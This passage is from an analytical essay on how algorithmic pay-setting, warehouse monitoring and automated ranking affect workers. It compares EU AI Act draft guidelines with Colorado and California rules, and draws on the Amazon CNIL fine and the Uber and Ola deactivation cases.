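Under a fixed commission of 25%, the fare determines the driver's pay. If the pricing algorithm lowers a fare from £20 to £16, the driver's pay drops from £15 to £12. An AI system that sets such fares therefore also sets pay, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

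Uber's dynamic pricing shows that a platform can at least partly separate fares from drivers' pay. It could lower the fare to £16 and still pay the driver £15. The pricing system might then escape the high-risk duties, while the system that calculates pay would have to meet them. Drivers may prefer a fixed commission that forces the company to share any increase in fares. Oddly, a platform that kept such a commission would have to treat its pricing system as high-risk, unless the fare came from a simple formula that was not AI.

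The fare and the driver's pay may be connected even if they are calculated separately. If the pay system always offers the driver between 50% and 80% of the fare, the fare still limits pay. The draft's rule that systems with joint outputs count as one would probably cover the fare and pay systems. A regulator could test for a connection by changing only the fare in a simulated trip and checking whether the offer to the driver changes.

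The test would not cover the effect of prices on the amount of work available. A fare increase that drives away passengers leaves drivers waiting longer, even if they earn the same for each trip. But if that effect made a pricing system high-risk, a restaurant's menu prices might count too, since they affect how many waiters it needs. The Commission therefore has good reason to include only systems used in setting pay. As a result, high-risk duties are unlikely to apply to how much a business charges customers or how many drivers it recruits, the two choices that can lengthen waiting most.

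### Contractors

Platforms in the United States usually treat their workers as independent contractors, and Colorado's new law on automated decisions does not protect contractors. In employment, it covers work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". A driver who believes a platform has misclassified them could argue that the law applies, but would first have to win the argument about employment status. Binns and colleagues mention a separate 2024 Colorado law that requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

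Employees get more from Colorado's new law, which expressly mentions "differentiated" compensation. Suppose a hospital's software offers one employed nurse $38 an hour for an extra shift and a similar colleague $42. The law treats materially worse pay than "similarly situated" people receive as a possible adverse outcome, which would entitle the lower-paid nurse to an explanation. However, the difference must also be likely to limit or fundamentally alter the nurse's pay or access to work, and $4 an hour on an occasional shift may not be enough. The nurse would also need to find out what the colleague was offered, and the law's required disclosures do not include colleagues' rates.

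California's privacy regulations cover contractors, and software that sets a driver's pay for each trip without human involvement clearly replaces a manager's judgment. But the limits described earlier also apply to drivers. The opt-out has an exception for pay, and a business could switch from individual explanations to statistical summaries as early as a driver's first morning.

Dubal doubts that better explanations would help much. Drivers in Europe used data protection law to win information about pay and dismissals from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, but they have not been able to turn it into systematic improvements. Equitable Growth adds that pay systems change too often for an explanation to make income predictable. The Oxford study is a partial counterexample, since its data on 1.5 million trips came through the same legal right. Pooled records can reveal a pattern that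 no individual driver could prove. However, it took a specialist organisation and a team of computer scientists to find the pattern, and the finding did not raise anyone's pay.

### Colorado's vetoed ban on individual wages

In 2026, Colorado came close to enacting *House Bill 26-1210*, which would have banned companies from setting a person's wage with an algorithm that analyses "surveillance data", meaning observed or inferred data about people's characteristics or behaviour. The bill covered contractors and employees, but not government workers. Its definition of a wage included "task assignments that have a direct impact on earnings", so a platform could not have avoided the ban by keeping rates equal and giving the best jobs to favoured drivers.

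Colorado's legislature passed the bill in May, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Polis called the bill redundant and objected that it covered any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount". The second objection, as Polis worded it, does not match the bill's text, which excluded factors that were only incidental.

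Polis was right that the bill was broad. An app that sends the nearest driver uses location data obtained by observing drivers, and which driver it sends affects what they earn. The platform would probably have needed an exception for data directly related to a worker's tasks. That exception also required the platform to tell workers in plain language what data it used and how.

The exception for individual wages based on seniority or performance could also have weakened the ban, because a platform might have described a driver's acceptance rate as performance. Paying less to people who accept low offers would be harder to defend as performance-based, since platforms usually want drivers to accept more trips.

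Other American laws signed in 2026 do less about individual pay. The American Economic Liberties Project, which supported the Colorado bill, says a new Maryland law covers grocery store prices. On 30 September, California's governor signed four laws on AI at work, but they cover discipline and dismissal, notice of mass layoffs, and surveillance, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

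Even the Colorado ban would not have helped the courier whose hourly earnings fell from $18 to $15. The platform caused that loss by recruiting more couriers, which it could do without any data about that courier.

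## How monitoring records lead to dismissal

A dismissal for poor performance depends on a record of what the worker did, and in a warehouse that record often begins with a handheld scanner. Software carries out most of the steps between a scan and a dismissal, using definitions and limits that people at the company chose in advance.

### From a scan to a dismissal

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, inspected two of Amazon's French warehouses in 2019, so monitoring there is unusually well documented. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that every scan created a record, from which the company calculated indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the CNIL's decision, if a worker on a scanner-based task made no scan for more than ten minutes,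 the gap was recorded as "idle time" and appeared as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard. Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to workers who accumulated too much idle time, or whose weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. The letter was meant to start a discussion about retraining, but the CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions did follow such letters.

| Step | Example | Who or what decides |
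|---|---|---|
| Event log | A scan of one item at 10:42:07 | The company chooses what the scanner records |
| Indicator | More than ten minutes without a scan counts as idle time | Software applies the company's definition |
| Rate | Items scanned per hour over a week | Software calculates it, and the company chooses which hours count |
| Threshold | A fall of more than 10% from the previous week | The company sets it |
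| Warning | A letter about the worker's performance | Software or a supervisor, depending on the employer |
| Dismissal | The end of the contract after repeated warnings | Usually a manager, though some platforms leave it to software |

The event log is probably the most accurate part of this process. An indicator is less reliable, because it treats the absence of a scan as a fact about the worker. Amazon told the CNIL that idle time typically had one of three causes: a technical problem, a worker who had not mastered the task and needed help, or excessive unauthorised breaks. Only the breaks are misconduct, but all three leave the same gap in the log. Unless a supervisor records the reason, it is lost when the minutes are added to a weekly total.

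Thresholds can also produce odd results. Suppose the company measures performance in items per hour, and a worker who normally scans 100 has one exceptional week at 112. Going back to 100 is a fall of 10.7%, which is enough for a letter. Neither a worker who slowed down by 9% every week nor one who always scanned 80 would get a letter on this ground.

An employer can use the same scanner to record, monitor and evaluate workers. A time clock that only stores each person's arrival time is recording. Software that alerts a supervisor to latecomers as they arrive is monitoring, and software that rates someone's attendance as poor is evaluating. EU law treats a system that only compiles records more lightly than one that monitors or evaluates people.

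Employers have respectable reasons to monitor workers. Amazon argued that supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations. A written threshold may also be fairer than a supervisor's impression, and a worker wrongly accused of slacking can point to the scans. These benefits depend on the flags being right nearly all the time, because even at a low error rate, errors accumulate over a year.

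### Three flags in a year

Suppose a warehouse employs 500 people who all do their jobs properly. Each week, every worker has a 2% chance of being flagged for something beyond their control, such as a jammed conveyor or unreadable labels. The employer dismisses anyone who is flagged three times in a year. The average worker gets about one flag a year (52 × 0.02 = 1.04), so the rule sounds lenient.

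If the flags are independent, the chance of three or more is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

P(3 or more) = 1 − 0.98⁵² − 52 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵¹ − 1,326 × 0.02² × 0.98⁵⁰

= 1 − 0.350 − 0.371 − 0.193 = 0.086

The figure 1,326 is the number of different pairs of weeks in a year. The result is 8.6%, so the employer would dismiss about 43 of the 500 workers, although none of them did anything wrong and no single flag was serious. If the count restarts every January, a worker who stays for five years has a 36% chance of reaching three flags in at least one of those years.

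These 43 people would be hard to tell apart from poor workers, because every dismissed person's file would contain three warnings. Suppose the warehouse also employs 25 people who slack off and get a flag in one week out of ten. About 23 of them would reach three flags and be dismissed. Nearly two-thirds of the 66 people dismissed would then be blameless.

The result is also very sensitive to the error rate. With a weekly error rate of 1% instead of 2%, the employer would dismiss about eight blameless workers a year, and with 4% it would dismiss about 173. An employer that found its indicator "98% accurate" in testing might not realise how many blameless workers it would dismiss because of the other 2%.

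The calculation assumes that flags are independent, so a flag in one week does not change a worker's chance of getting another. This is probably not quite true, because many causes last more than a week. A back injury that slows someone down for three weeks could produce all three flags. Some people may also face a higher risk all year because of a disability or poor wireless reception in the aisle where they work. Suppose 100 of the 500 workers have a weekly chance of 6% and the other 400 have 1%. The average is still 2%, but the employer would now dismiss about 67 people, 61 of them from the group of 100.

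If network failures caused all the flags and hit the whole workforce in the same weeks, each person's chance of dismissal would still be 8.6%. But the employer would dismiss nobody in most years. In a bad year, the rule would require it to dismiss all 500 workers, and someone would presumably notice the problem. Dependence between flags can also help workers, for instance if retraining after a first flag makes a second less likely.

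If a supervisor checks every flag within a few days and cancels three-quarters of the mistaken ones, the weekly chance of a mistaken flag that stands falls to 0.5%, and the employer dismisses about one blameless worker a year instead of 43. A review held only after the third flag is likely to be much less effective, because the first flag may be eleven months old by then and people may no longer remember the conveyor.

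The percentages here are illustrative. An employer could work out its own by checking a random sample of flags, but employers do not usually publish real error rates.

### The French fine and the appeal

Checking an old flag requires old records, but in the French case the CNIL ruled that Amazon kept too many. On 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs the warehouses, €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners, but it objected to three indicators and to Amazon keeping all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days.

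Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, the court found that the indicators did not go beyond what the company's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health or safety. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons for each indicator.

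| Indicator | What triggers it | The CNIL's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between two scans while storing items | It follows a worker's actions to the nearest second | It identifies handling errors and does not make anyone work faster |
| Idle time | More than ten minutes without a scan | Workers may have to justify any interruption | It ignores shorter pauses and does not affect legal breaks |
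| Latency | A gap of one to ten minutes around breaks or the start or end of a shift | Workers may have to justify even very short interruptions | It applies only at a few moments in the day |

The court still considered the 31 days unlawful, because Amazon had not shown why it needed every indicator for that long. It called this serious negligence and reduced the fine to €15 million. Amazon had not contested some smaller violations, including a failure to inform temporary workers properly about its use of their data.

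The two decisions are about collecting and keeping data, and neither establishes whether Amazon dismissed anyone unfairly. The court's answer on idle time is persuasive on privacy, since ten minutes is a long pause and a supervisor has good reason to ask about it. But three such pauses would not necessarily be a good reason to dismiss someone.

The limit on storage could make a dismissal harder to contest. The CNIL suggested that weekly statistics for each worker would be enough for appraisals. Suppose a February warning about gaps between scans counts towards a dismissal in November. If the employer has kept the warning but deleted the individual scans, the worker can no longer show that a broken conveyor caused the gaps. Keeping every scan for a year would preserve this evidence, but it would also give the employer a year of detailed surveillance. It might be better to show workers each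 flag when it arises and keep the underlying scans only if they dispute it.

The CNIL's findings are good evidence of how the system worked at the two warehouses, which had 2,714 permanent employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. They do not show how many awareness letters Amazon sent or how many people it dismissed afterwards. The thresholds may also have changed. During the proceedings, Amazon announced that it would raise the limit for idle time to 30 minutes and keep the data for seven days, but that was before it won the part of the case about the indicators.

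Counting dismissals would miss many of the workers, because a company can let a temporary worker's assignment end and not offer another, without giving three warnings. Amazon's warehouses in France used 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019, according to Wolters Kluwer.

### How workers deal with the scanner

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied this kind of tracking from the workers' side. They spent two years on ethnographic research into Amazon's warehouses, following workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. The tracking system combined productivity metrics, devices, and barcodes on products and workers' badges. Its records did not always match the work people had done, and someone had to step in to resolve the difference. Whether a worker gets a flag may therefore depend on whether a busy manager has time to correct the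 record.

Workers also responded with what they called "tricks". To explain these, Cheon and Erickson use the idea of a "work game", which the sociologist Michael Burawoy developed while working in a factory. Burawoy's colleagues sped up their machines to beat their quotas and treated it as a game. This made dull work bearable and gave the workers a sense of control over their day, but it also raised output, which benefited the company. Cheon and Erickson found that some resistance in the warehouses similarly involved going along with the system. They distinguish active and passive forms of this from resistance that involves no consent.

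If these tricks keep a worker's recorded rate up without more work, the rate partly measures skill at handling the system. An employer that set its standard from the recorded rates would put pressure on new workers who had not learned the tricks, even if they moved as many parcels as everyone else. Workers who knew the tricks would have a reason to keep quiet about them.

Sixteen interviews can show that a practice exists and how workers experience it, but not what share of Amazon's workers it affects. People who discuss their jobs online may also have more complaints, or know more tricks, than their colleagues. Cheon and Erickson cite earlier warehouse research in which managers used algorithmic scores as grounds for discipline or dismissal, so the practice is not limited to the people they interviewed. They also write that most such systems outside platform work support employees' decisions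 without targeting individual productivity, except in warehouses and call centres. Amazon is therefore a poor guide to how often monitoring leads to dismissal in shops or offices.

### Deactivation at Uber and Ola

On a platform, a record can lead to dismissal much more directly. A ride-hailing company may close a driver's account without earlier warning after software detects signs of fraud. The 2% calculation does not describe this well, because a single mistake can be enough to close an account.

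Uber drivers challenged such closures in Amsterdam. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that on 14 April 2021 a court there ordered Uber to restore several British drivers' accounts within a week. In a short decision, the court concluded that the dismissals could be regarded as based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

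The better-known rulings came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023 and were mainly about access to information. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the Uber cases, describes drivers who were notified that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They had no personal contact with the company and lost a significant part of their income. They asked the court to order Uber to disclose information about their personal data. In another case decided that day, Uber had deactivated the accounts of six British drivers it accused of fraud or other harmful activity. Those drivers also wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set prices.

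WageIndicator describes the Ola case, which is sometimes grouped with the deactivations, as a dispute over access to data. The drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and to learn how Ola allocated rides. A fraud score can exist for months before it affects anyone, so drivers have good reason to ask for it before their accounts are closed.

The court largely sided with the drivers, including where algorithms had contributed to account terminations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a further ruling ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional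 day. Eurofound traces that ruling to the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

Dismissed workers may need an explanation to get their jobs back, though having one doesn't guarantee that they will. A driver accused of "fraud" can hardly answer the accusation without knowing which trip it concerns. If the driver learns that the app recorded two logins from different cities, they may be able to show that a new phone caused the discrepancy.

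Organisations chose to bring these cases to court. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a chapter on the litigation, calls it strategic and names the App Drivers union and Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that also helped with the Oxford study of Uber pay. Organisations that litigate strategically tend to pick strong cases that could set a precedent. The judgments are solid evidence that Uber closed particular accounts in this way, but they don't show how many accounts it wrongly closed. To show how common the problem is, a company would have to publish how many workers it flagged, warned and dismissed in a year, and how many of those decisions it reversed.

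### What the EU draft covers

The EU's AI Act can apply to monitoring long before a dismissal, because the European Commission's draft guidelines do not require any change to the contract. Either monitoring or evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour is enough if it is systematic, including during a probationary period. Performance includes speed and quality. Behaviour includes punctuality, compliance with workplace rules and even involvement with trade unions, although other laws may forbid employers to monitor union involvement at all.

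If a trained model produced Amazon's idle-time indicator, the system would very probably be high-risk even if nobody received a letter. If the indicator only applies a fixed ten-minute rule, it may be ordinary software, which the Act does not cover. High-risk status would not conflict with the French ruling that the indicator is lawful, since the Act allows high-risk systems and the Commission accepts that supervision is a normal part of employment.

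The draft does not cover transaction logging done solely to meet a legal obligation, or AI used solely for safety or to protect property. Amazon defended its 1.25-second indicator partly on grounds of safety, but it also used scanner data to appraise workers every week, so the safety exclusion would probably not apply.

Another exclusion can keep a system that supports people in their work out of the high-risk tier, if it flags problems only to the worker and was not designed to push them to produce more. For example, a scanner might beep when someone stores two items too quickly. The system is probably outside the tier if only the worker hears the beep and can check the shelf, but probably inside it if the event appears on a supervisor's screen next to the worker's name.

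Three of the Commission's examples show how these rules work together.

| | Tutoring platform | Parcel tracker | Attendance report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score | Checks labels and routes for possible mistakes | Compiles attendance records that employees entered themselves |
| Who acts on the output | The system suspends or closes the account | The employee in charge corrects the problem | Managers receive the report each month and make their own evaluations |
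| Classification | High-risk | Outside the listed uses | A listed use, but exempt |

The tutoring platform described earlier is covered on more than one ground. Its score evaluates the teachers, and a permanent closure ends their work as a dismissal would. A month's suspension is less clearly covered, because the Commission describes termination as final and irrevocable, but it may still count as a material change to the terms of work. The difference may matter little to a tutor whose students find someone else during that month.

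The Commission places the parcel tracker outside the high-risk tier because its purpose is to keep deliveries moving, and any monitoring of staff is incidental. This holds only if nobody also intends the system to assess performance. The condition is necessary because a misrouted parcel can usually be traced to an employee. If the vendor added a monthly table of mistakes per employee for managers, the tracker would become a tool for evaluating staff.

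The draft's definition of termination also covers redundancies, and decisions not to renew a fixed-term contract if those decisions are "AI driven". That could matter a great deal in warehouses that rely on temporary staff. But the Commission exempts a system that merely reminds a manager that a contract is about to expire, because the outcome then follows from the contract. This reasoning is convincing if the contract was always going to end, but less so if the manager gets the reminder, looks at the worker's idle time on another screen and decides not to offer a new contract. The reminder system would still be exempt, so any protection would have to come from the rules on the monitoring system.

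### Dismissal on the strength of an attendance report

The attendance report can lead to dismissal even though the Commission exempts it as preparatory work under the filter. The system collects entries from the timekeeping application and sends them to managers on a fixed date. It does not score or flag anyone, or recommend anything. But if the July report lists four late arrivals for one employee, the manager could dismiss that person without looking at anything else.

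The system would probably remain exempt, because its classification depends on what its provider intended, which was to compile records for managers who would make their own evaluations. The employee could still use national rules on unfair dismissal and their right to see and correct their personal data under data protection law. But the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to the provider or the employer.

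There is a good case for this result. A manager could have dismissed the same person after reading a paper timesheet. The employee entered the times, so they are well placed to say whether the times are right. A vendor also cannot know its obligations in advance if they depend on what a manager later does.

Compiling records can still introduce mistakes. If an employee works from ten on Monday night until six on Tuesday morning, a faulty report might show an early departure on Monday and an absence on Tuesday. A vendor that had to test its system thoroughly would probably find the fault, but a manager who trusts the report might not, especially if it looks tidy and the fault affects only night workers.

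The layout of the report can matter too. A dashboard that puts the people with the most late arrivals at the top is close to a ranking, and one that marks a name in red after the third late arrival flags an employee. On the Commission's description, the red mark would take the system outside the example. The employer could get the same result without the mark by stating in the staff handbook that three late arrivals in a year mean dismissal. An AI system would then compile the records, a clerk would count the late arrivals and a manager would sign the dismissal letter. None of this would clearly be high-risk, although a blameless worker with a 2% chance of a wrong entry each week would again have an 8.6% chance of losing the job within the year.

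One passage in the draft might lead to a different answer, though it is about functions that feed another AI system, and in this example the report goes straight to a manager. Under that passage, preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system keep their exemption only if they do not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of an individual case. A report that is the only evidence for a dismissal has certainly influenced that case.

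## Preparing, advising and deciding: the test of influence

A manager who dismisses someone because of a software-generated attendance report is using the software as managers have long used paper records. But if the software recommends whom to dismiss, the manager may do little more than approve the recommendation. Laws that regulate decisions have to distinguish between these cases, and the EU, Colorado and California do so in different ways.

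### One redundancy list

Suppose a logistics company must cut 20 of the 200 jobs at a warehouse. A trained model predicts each worker's future performance from attendance, scan rates and past appraisals, and ranks all 200. The personnel department sends the 20 lowest-ranked names to the site manager, who has the authority to change the list. One manager might sign it after ten minutes. Another might spend two days reading files and talking to supervisors, and replace three of the names before signing.

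| | Signed after ten minutes | Signed after two days, with three names changed |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidelines | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered |
| California | Covered | Probably not covered |

In the EU, the result depends on what the provider built the system to do, not on how carefully the manager reviews the ranking. In Colorado, it depends mainly on whether the ranking affected the outcome. Of the three, only California exempts a decision from its rules on automated decisions because a manager reviewed the ranking carefully.

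### The EU filter

The ranking tool is on the EU's high-risk list because it evaluates workers' performance and because redundancy counts as termination. The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use, because it cannot change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so if a person's sign-off could remove that status, a provider could avoid all the other duties by meeting this one.

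A provider can still claim the exemption known as the filter if its system meets any one of four conditions. The Commission wants all four to be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

| Condition | What may qualify | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting scanned files into text, or finding duplicates | Scoring or ranking the files, or marking some as "less useful" |
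| Improving finished human work | Clearer wording in a promotion report that a manager has completed | A substantially different conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing that a finished decision departs from earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment |
| A preparatory task | Indexing, searching, or supplying the relevant legal rules | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

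The ranking tool meets none of the four conditions. It ranks people, no manager has finished a list for it to improve or check, and its output is an evaluation of each worker. How the manager uses the list can matter only as evidence that the tool's own task is minor, and ranking 200 people for dismissal is not a minor task.

The company might do better by reversing the order. Suppose the manager chooses the 20 names first, and an AI system then compares the list with earlier redundancy rounds and flags an unusual number of part-timers. This could qualify as detecting a pattern, provided that someone properly reviews the discrepancy. But if the system proposed replacing five of the names, it would change the prospects of ten people, five who would keep their jobs and five who would lose them, and would no longer be improving or checking the manager's work.

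A system that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. Predicting who will work well is clearly profiling. Sorting people by a plain fact is not necessarily profiling, and the Commission gives age, sex and height as examples of such facts.

The profiling rule protects managers as well as workers. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for recruitment decisions that depart from company policy but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That evaluation is profiling, so the system does not qualify for the filter. An employer that wanted to know which managers repeatedly put part-timers on redundancy lists might face the same problem. Its system could probably flag an unusual list and stay exempt, but not if it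 also scored the manager who wrote the list.

An exempt system can still determine who loses a job. Suppose a company decides to dismiss the 20 people with the shortest service, and uses AI only to extract start dates from scanned contracts. That looks like a narrow procedural task, and a clerk can sort the dates in a spreadsheet. But if the system reads 2011 as 2017, someone with fifteen years' service could be put on the list. The worker can prove the mistake with the original contract, while most people could not prove a mistake in a prediction of their future performance. This is a fair reason to regulate date extraction and performance prediction differently, although the worker first has to learn that a wrong date caused the dismissal.

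Advice is harder to classify than extraction or ranking. In the Commission's examples for officials who handle public benefits, a system that supplies legal provisions and internal guidelines may be preparatory, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's case is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. By analogy, an assistant that tells a personnel officer how much notice the law requires in a redundancy could be exempt, but one that its provider intended to advise on whether a named worker's record justifies dismissal would probably be high-risk.

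### Colorado's test

The Colorado General Assembly defined "materially influence" in two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. The bill lists ways an output can do this, including constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending. It excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

A ranking that produces the redundancy list easily meets this definition when the manager signs the list after ten minutes. It probably also meets it after the two-day review, because the manager started from the model's list and 17 of the 20 names came from it. The company would have a better argument if the manager had put the ranking aside and chosen 20 people from the personnel files without going back to it.

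The two parts of the definition can give different answers for different workers. Suppose the company replaces the ranking with a score out of 100 for each worker, then dismisses everyone below 60. Supervisors award up to 95 points for skills and experience, and software adds up to five for reliability.

| Worker | Supervisors' points | Software's points | Total | Result with the full five software points |
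|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 1 | 59, dismissed | 63, keeps the job |
| B | 40 | 1 | 41, dismissed | 45, still dismissed |
| C | 80 | 1 | 81, keeps the job | 85, still keeps the job |

The software controls only 5% of the points, yet worker A lost the job because of it, so the company would find it difficult to argue that 5% was trivial in A's case. The score made no difference for B, who may therefore have no right to an explanation of it. The weight an employer gives a tool is a poor measure of its influence, because the influence also depends on how close the worker is to the cut-off. Even a large weight may change nothing for someone far above or below it.

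The company cannot know in advance whose result the software will change, so notifying everyone would be safest. This need not cost much, since the bill accepts a prominent public notice. The EU avoids the problem by classifying the whole system, whether or not it changed a particular person's result.

Colorado is more lenient towards summaries. Its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) excludes a tool used only for tasks such as condensing, translating or arranging information for "human review of administrative processing". Suppose the site manager asks an AI assistant for a five-line summary of each personnel file. One worker's summary includes two warnings but leaves out a commendation and the fact that a supervisor later withdrew one of the warnings. The summary contains no score or recommendation, but a manager with 200 files to read may never open the original.

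The exclusion has no express condition about influence, so the company could argue that it covers this assistant. A worker could reply that choosing people for redundancy is not "administrative processing", a phrase the bill does not define. Another exclusion, for using ADMT to present information for human review, applies only if the system produces no score, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Choosing which facts to include in a five-line summary may involve an inference about what matters, but a court would have to read "inference" very broadly to include every summary.

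The bill sets a demanding standard for human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But this standard applies to the review a worker can request after an adverse outcome, so a careful review before the dismissal does not by itself free the employer from the law.

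A reviewer who follows the standard could notice the withdrawn warning. The right to correct personal data does not extend to scores, so a worker who gets a wrong absence removed from the record may still have to rely on the reviewer to reconsider the ranking based on it.

The attorney general may adopt presumptions, examples and objective indicators to clarify what counts as material influence. A presumption that a ranking influences any decision made from it would spare workers from proving what the manager was thinking. The employer could rebut it by showing that the manager had relied on other evidence.

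### California's way out

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed a test closer to Colorado's. Its *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The last category would have included a tool whose score a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a decision.

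In public comments published by the CPPA, one commenter objected that this would regulate human decisions merely because technology had informed them, and gave the example of a business that consults a review website before choosing a plumber. The example is a little unfair, because the rules concern significant decisions such as dismissal, but the worry is reasonable. Managers now use software to prepare almost everything they read, so a loose test of assistance could cover nearly every decision they make.

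The agency dropped "substantially facilitate". The final definition, as Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes it, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". According to Argento, Tran-Nguyen and Kelley in *California’s Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

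The manager who signs after ten minutes has the authority to decide but has hardly analysed anything, so the ranking tool still counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The company must tell workers before using it and explain it if they ask. It must also either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, because the exceptions for hiring, pay and work assignments do not cover dismissal.

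The two-day review probably satisfies all three requirements, as long as the manager understands what the ranking measures. The tool would then fall outside the ADMT rules, so the company would not have to provide the notice, the explanation or the opt-out. It may still have to assess the privacy risks of monitoring its staff, but it would not have to tell the 20 people who lose their jobs that a model proposed most of their names.

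Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns that companies may claim that humans monitor automated decisions when they do so "in name only". The regulations give some protection against this, since a manager who simply approves the output does not meet the definition of human involvement. But it is hard to find out what the manager did, because a worker who receives no notice has little reason to ask, and a manager's signature looks the same whether or not they reviewed the output.

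Employers have a strong incentive to stay outside the rules. Argento and colleagues, who advise employers, suggest comparing the cost of avoiding the requirements with the cost of complying, and say that modest adjustments can often greatly reduce an employer's exposure. They recommend policies and training to make human review adequate. Vendors may also offer settings that allow for such review.

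This can help workers. If the rules persuade a company to give a trained manager two days with the files instead of ten minutes, the three people whose names came off the list have gained more than a notice would have given them. But once the employer says the review has taken place, California no longer guarantees workers the notice and explanation they need to check it. The state could have kept both for every ranking used in a dismissal and let careful review remove only the opt-out.

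### Scores that arrive from somewhere else

The person who signs a dismissal may not know how the figures behind it were calculated. A staffing agency might send the warehouse a reliability score for each temporary worker, and the site manager might ask back only those who score above 70. The agency could say it only provides information, while the manager could say the agency assessed the workers.

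In the EU, an AI system that produces the score would be high-risk under either answer if its provider intended it for evaluating workers. Evaluation is a listed use even if someone else makes the decision later. Colorado's law requires a covered decision, but the company that produced the score need not be the one making it. If the manager uses 70 as a cut-off, the score constrains the choice and so affects the outcome. Under California's final rules, coverage depends on what the manager does with the score, so a proper review could take it outside the definition. Under the 2024 draft, the same score would have counted if it was a primary factor.

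A **productivity rate** may come from simple arithmetic, such as dividing 800 parcels by eight hours to get 100 an hour. Software that does only this is not an AI system under the EU's AI Act. In Colorado, ADMT need not be AI, so a program that calculates the rate from named workers' scans could qualify. The employer might argue that the exclusions for calculators and databases apply, but those exclusions fit a program that stores the scans better than one that turns them into a measure for choosing whom to dismiss.

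Software can also influence a decision by determining who gets examined. Suppose a system flags 30 of the 200 warehouse workers for a performance review, and a manager studies all 30 files before dismissing 20 people. Even if the manager reviews the files well, the other 170 workers were never at risk. In a similar example on public benefits, the Commission treats a system that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a human case handler then investigates. The flag exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay and possibly refusal.

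This is a problem for California's definition. A manager who knows what the flag means, reads every flagged file and can reject any name appears to provide human involvement, even though nobody has compared those 30 people with the rest. The requirement to analyse other relevant information might oblige the manager to read some unflagged files too. Otherwise the manager can remove people who were wrongly flagged but can't find those who were wrongly left off the list.

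### How much a signature protects

Software is unusually hard to override in a redundancy round because the number of jobs to cut is fixed. If the manager removes a name from the list of 20, someone else must lose their job. Suppose six of the names are mistakes and the manager finds three. The manager might replace them with the next three people in the ranking, but that ranking comes from the same model that made the mistakes. A thorough review would have to cover workers just above the cut-off as well as those below it, and the manager would have to justify the change to the people newly selected.

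The research on overriding shop schedules found that managers can sometimes improve on software, but this is weak evidence that sign-off protects people from wrongful dismissal. A store manager who changes a rota soon sees whether there were enough people on the tills, whereas a manager who signs a redundancy list rarely discovers how a dismissed worker would have performed. Without that feedback, it is hard to learn when to distrust the software's ranking.

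In two of the Commission's examples mentioned earlier, human oversight has little practical effect. The ride-hailing platform has formal human oversight of drivers' pay, but appeals rarely change the amounts the algorithm sets. The teachers and doctors can appeal against their assigned posts, but the administration relies on the system to finalise the placements. These hypothetical cases show why the Commission is unwilling to treat a human's presence as proof that a human made the decision, though they are not evidence of how often reviewers defer to software.

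An employer could get better evidence by recording how often managers change the output. Suppose its managers have signed lists with 200 names in total and never replaced one. If each name had an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance that all 200 were right would be:

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035, or about 1 in 28,500

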